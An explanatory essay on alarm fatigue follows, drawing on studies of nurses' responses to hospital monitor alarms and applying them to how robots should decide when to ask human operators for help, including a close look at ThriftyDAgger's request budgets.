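In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. They timed how long a nurse took to enter or look into the room after a potentially critical alarm, if no clinician was already there, and counted the nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The table gives the response times their statistical model estimated.

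| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Response times tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. The bottom row is uncertain because it includes only 27 alarms in intensive care, and its difference from the middle row could be chance in both units. The study was also too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. A slower response may have been reasonable, since only 1% of the ward alarms were actionable. A nurse who has seen a loose sensor cause 80 alarms has good reason to expect that it caused the next one. Bonafide and colleagues say their results are consistent with alarm fatigue but need further study.

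Their larger study, of 100 children and 38 nurses, supports the idea that nurses can often tell which alarms matter. Nurses took over 10 minutes on average to respond, and fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017). But they responded to actionable alarms in under one minute on average, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* The long delays were therefore mostly for alarms that needed no action. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable and an average can hide a dangerous delay.

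The nurses had other information, such as the type of alarm and what they knew about the child. Livernois reports in *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* that they took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms. They also responded faster if an earlier alarm had needed intervention, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*.

Response times also varied with workload and experience. Nurses with one patient took 3.5 minutes to respond, and those with more took 10.6. Response times rose by 15% with each hour of the shift, which doubles them in about five hours. Nurses with a year's experience or less took 4.4 minutes, half as long as more experienced nurses. The researchers suggest that long-term exposure to nonactionable alarms may matter more than exposure in the last few hours. Another explanation is that new nurses are less able to recognize harmless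 alarms and so hurry to more of them.

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) also found that the slowdown depends on the type of alarm. The study analysed 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments and measured how long staff took to confirm each one on the monitor. The median was 11 seconds for the most severe alarms and 132 seconds for less severe ones. An extra 100 alarms an hour added less than a second to the first figure and about 21 seconds to the second. The study could not separate true alarms from false ones, so the delay may come from workload rather than distrust. The results still suggest that a robot should distinguish urgent requests from routine ones, provided that it reserves the urgent signal for urgent cases.

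### Matching responses to the share of true alarms

One explanation for alarm fatigue is that people match how often they respond to how often the alarm is right. About 90% of subjects did this in the laboratory tests reported in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995). If 30% of alarms were true, for example, they would respond to about 30% of them. The other 10% of subjects responded to all alarms or to none.

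Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 15% of alarms are true and the person responds to a random 15%, they miss 85% of the true ones. Responding is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure exceeds 1.5%, using the cost rule's figures for a quick helper. Each alarm here has a 15% chance of being true, so this person should respond every time.

A designer may need a different threshold if they expect people to respond to alarms only about as often as the alarms are true. The table gives invented results for three thresholds in 10,000 episodes, of which 100 would fail. The last column assumes that the person responds to alarms at random, at a rate equal to the share that are true.

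| Threshold | Failures that raise an alarm | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Failures that get a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90 | 495 | 15% | 14 |
| Medium | 60 | 50 | 55% | 33 |
| Strict | 30 | 5 | 86% | 26 |

If the person answered every alarm, the loose threshold would be best, because 90 failures would get a response. If the person instead answers alarms only about as often as they are true, more than twice as many failures get a response with the medium threshold as with the loose one. An engineer who tests the monitor without the people who answer it would therefore probably choose the wrong threshold.

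The nurses in Philadelphia did much better than random matching because they could use other information. A robot can help its operator similarly by sending a picture of the scene and the reason for the alarm. This may be safer than raising the threshold, which would detect fewer failures.

In a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, Schuler (2024, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*) found that people were more likely to act on an alarm without checking it when more of the alarms were true. They were also more likely to trust silence when it more reliably meant that nothing was wrong. When the system performed worse, they checked its advice against other information more often. A loose threshold therefore weakens the response to alarms by making more of them false, while a strict one misses more problems and so gives people reason to keep checking when there is no alarm.

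Schuler also tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable the system is. Those who were told adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who had to learn from experience. Telling an operator that 15% of a robot's alarms are true is easy, but it could also encourage matching unless the operator knows how serious a missed failure would be.

### The cost of interruptions

Alarms take up time even when a person trusts every one. At the rate in San Francisco, a nurse with two patients would hear 187 alarms in a 12-hour shift. If each took 30 seconds to handle, the nurse would spend more than an hour and a half on alarms, plus the time needed to resume interrupted work.

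Laboratory researchers study how people respond to false alarms by giving them a second task. In Schuler's experiments, people had to keep a moving marker on target while an automated aid warned them about threats in a set of images. They could check the images themselves, but checking took attention away from the marker. Some of their changes in strategy made them less accurate at finding threats but left more attention for tracking. Skipping a check can therefore be a deliberate choice about how to use limited attention.

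People may do better without an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), which cites research by Wickens and Dixon among others. They may continue to depend on such an aid anyway. Above that level, an aid that is right more often than the person improves performance, but not as much as simply following its advice would.

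The limit doesn't hold for every system. In a later experiment with alarms that tended to miss events, people did better with the alarms than without them, even at a reliability of 69%. At that level, though, they also put in more effort and did worse on the second task. Because the errors were mostly missed events, the result doesn't show that people would tolerate as many false alarms.

A limit on overall reliability is also a poor guide when failures are rare. In the earlier example of a robot that fails in 1% of episodes, the alarm is right in 95% of episodes, well above the limit, but only 15% of its alarms are true. An alarm that never went off would be right in 99% of episodes. To predict how people will respond, a designer needs to know what share of alarms are true and how many alarms occur per hour.

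### Changing the limits and adding delays

Hospitals can reduce alarms by changing the limits or by waiting to see whether a reading returns to normal. At Dartmouth-Hitchcock, a medical centre in New Hampshire, lowering the blood oxygen limit from 88% to 80% cut those alarms by 88%, according to Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management*. Waiting 15 seconds before sounding the alarm cut the remainder by 71%, leaving about one in 29 of the original alarms.

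Delaying an alarm can prevent false alarms because many abnormal readings are brief. In the San Francisco cardiac unit, 6,196 alarms concerned a change in the heart's electrical signal that can indicate a poor blood supply. The medical criterion requires the change to last at least a minute, but 91% of the alarms were shorter. A one-minute delay would have removed nearly all of those without losing any that met the criterion.

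Uber used the same reasoning when it suppressed emergency braking, but a car at 45 mph travels about 990 feet in 15 seconds. A delay is suitable only if the harm develops slowly compared with the wait. Fifteen seconds adds little for a ward patient whose nurse typically takes several minutes to arrive, but even half a second may be too long when a gripper is about to crush a glass.

On Dartmouth's orthopaedic unit, emergencies that required a rapid response team fell by about two thirds in the 10 months after the pulse oximetry system was introduced, according to Health Data Management's *Pulse Oximetry System Slashes Rescue Events*. The system paged nurses only after a reading had been past the limit for more than 30 seconds. The unit had no continuous monitoring before, so the result supports using a system with few alarms over having no continuous monitoring, but doesn't show whether such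 a system is better than one with many alarms. Outcomes later improved on all the other surgical units that adopted the system, but not on the medical units (APSF's *Postoperative Monitoring*).

*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (2016) describes a pilot project in a transplant and cardiac intensive care unit. The hospital changed alarm limits, lengthened delays, retrained the nurses and switched off some alarms, including a tone that sounded after every blood pressure measurement. These steps were not enough to improve alarm fatigue.

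In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial of reducing or removing alarms on 18 hospital wards in Melbourne. The alarms came mainly from pressure pads that alert staff when a patient at risk of falling gets up. Each ward started with its usual number of alarms, then switched at a randomly chosen time to fewer or none.

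Before the trial, a committee of managers and clinicians decided that the alarms would have to prevent 2 falls per 1,000 bed days to justify their cost and disturbance. This threshold is a form of the cost rule because it sets how many falls the hospital would accept to avoid the burden of the alarms.

On wards that reduced their alarms, the estimated rise was 0.22 falls per 1,000 bed days, and the upper limit of the estimate was just under 2, barely within what the trial counted as acceptable. On wards that aimed to eliminate alarms, the upper limit was 3.68, so the trial couldn't rule out an unacceptable rise. Patients on those wards reported that their sleep was less disturbed. Many wards missed their targets for alarm use in some months, which would tend to hide any real difference.

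Evidence on lasting improvement is limited. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications and found that the benefits varied. Few studies directly measured whether staff watched patients better or whether the improvements lasted. Reminders may help. In a study of 115 nurses, response times fell by 15% to 23% in the group that used a reminder tool but did not improve in the comparison group (*Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, 2026). The groups were not randomised, so other differences between them could have contributed.

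### From nurses to robot operators

These results apply most directly to a person who supervises several robots and decides when to walk over to one. Like a nurse, the operator can delay a response or ignore an alarm. A remote agent with a queue of questions, however, has to give some answer to each one before taking the next. A tired agent may answer quickly but carelessly, and response times would not reveal that. In the cost rule, slow responses raise *a*, the cost of asking, and careless answers raise *r*, the chance of failure after asking.

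A company therefore needs to measure wrong answers as well as delays, and compare both with the number of needless questions each agent has recently received. Waymo has not published these figures, and nobody has shown that fatigue caused the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

### Setting thresholds from a budget

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) starts from the demands on a person's time, whereas most of the robot methods in the earlier cases start from an error rate, which then determines the number of requests. The robot learns a task from demonstrations, then hands control to a person when it needs help and learns from the corrections. The person chooses how often the robot should ask for help, such as at 1% of its steps, and the algorithm computes the thresholds from that rate.

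1. Train several copies of the policy on different samples of the demonstrations. The more their proposed movements differ, the more novel the situation.
2. Train another network to estimate the chance that the robot will complete the task from its current position, counting later success for less. One minus this estimate is the risk.
3. Collect both scores for every situation the robot has met so far.
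4. With a budget of 1%, set each threshold at the value that only 1% of those scores exceed.
5. Hand control to the person when either score exceeds its threshold.
6. Return control when the robot's proposed movement is close enough to the person's and the risk is below its median.
7. After each episode, retrain the policy and the risk estimate with the new data.

The two scores cover different problems. A ring wedged against a peg may look familiar from earlier attempts, so its novelty score is low, but the robot is unlikely to succeed from there. In an unfamiliar scene, the risk estimate is unreliable, so high novelty alone triggers a request.

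The stricter condition for returning control to the robot prevents rapid switching. If the robot took over again as soon as the risk fell below the threshold, a small increase in risk could send control back to the person a moment later.

Because either score can trigger a request, the total can exceed the budget. In a simulated task of placing a ring over a peg, novelty triggered a switch at 1.15% of steps and risk at another 0.79%. Each rate is close to the 1% budget, but the total is 1.94%. An operator who wants a total of 1% should give each score about half the budget.

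The table compares ThriftyDAgger with three earlier methods on this task. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger ask for help when they predict the robot's movement would differ from the person's. With HG-DAgger, the person watches and decides when to take over. The middle columns show averages for successful training episodes.

| Method | Interventions per episode | Human actions per episode | Success alone after training | Success with help |
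|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person least often but kept them longest. Whether this is a lighter burden depends on how much time each interruption wastes. Hoque and colleagues define the burden as

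**number of interventions × (time lost in switching + length of an intervention)**

with time measured in robot steps and one human action per step. On these figures, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden than SafeDAgger if switching costs more than about 8 steps, but less than LazyDAgger only if it costs more than about 52. It suits a person who has to walk over from another room better than one who is already holding the controls.

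The perfect score with help is also uncertain, because after 20 successes in 20 trials the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Hoque and colleagues also tested ThriftyDAgger on a surgical robot that threaded a cable around pegs. Without help, it succeeded in 12 of 15 trials, compared with 10 for HG-DAgger. With help, both methods succeeded in all 15.

### Ten people and three robots

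Hoque and colleagues then measured the effect on people. Ten participants supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game, which they had to pause whenever a robot asked for help. With HG-DAgger, they watched the robots the whole time and did not play.

| Method | Interventions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
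| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, participants found 58% more pairs in a memory game than with LazyDAgger, and the robots they supervised completed 80% more tasks. Participants also reported less frustration and mental load than with SafeDAgger or HG-DAgger.

Fewer interruptions probably explain only part of this. LazyDAgger interrupted people less than half as often as SafeDAgger, yet people found only about three more pairs, a small difference given how much the scores varied. ThriftyDAgger cut interruptions by only another fifth, but people found 12 more pairs. The robots' requests may have come at more useful moments, and people spent less time controlling the robots overall.

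The study is also too small and too short to measure alarm fatigue. Each method ran for only 350 steps, while the Philadelphia results suggest that fatigue may build up over a shift or even years. The study supports choosing requests carefully, but doesn't establish how an operator would respond after a thousand of them.

### What a budget leaves out

A budget fixes how often a robot asks for help, but not how many failures it misses. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 decisions a day and may ask for help with 100 of them. The table shows the best it could do with a perfect confidence score if the threshold keeps adjusting to maintain the budget.

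| Decisions that would fail | Failures caught | Failures missed | Needless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 100 | 200 | 0 |

In the last row, a worn gripper or a new task has tripled the number of failures, but the operator still gets 100 requests a day and so can't detect the change from the request rate. With a fixed threshold, the number of requests would have risen. In the first row, the robot has improved but still uses its full budget, so 80% of its requests are needless. A budget meant to protect people from interruptions can therefore make alarm fatigue more likely as the robot improves.

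Hoque and colleagues suggest changing the budget over time, for example by lowering it at night, when fewer people are available, or after training, when the robot needs less help. Lowering it after training would reduce needless requests. Lowering it at night is riskier, because having fewer operators doesn't reduce the number of failures. The robot should do less work at night or switch to safer tasks, so that the available operators can handle its remaining requests.

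Later systems use other information to set the threshold. ARMADA, in which several robots share a pool of operators, adjusts it after missed failures as well as false alarms. A team using a budget can do something similar by recording every failure that happened without a request. Dropped parts are easy to record because someone will find them on the floor. To catch damage that would otherwise stay hidden until a customer opens the box, the team has to inspect a random sample of the work the robot completed without asking.

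The budget is most useful as a limit on how much work to give the robots. The team can first choose a threshold by weighing the burden of asking against the harm of failing, then count the requests it produces. If operators can answer 100 requests a day and the threshold produces 300, the team needs a better robot, more operators or fewer tasks. Changing the threshold to produce only 100 requests would make the workload manageable, but the robot would then act alone in 200 cases a day where the team had already decided it should ask.
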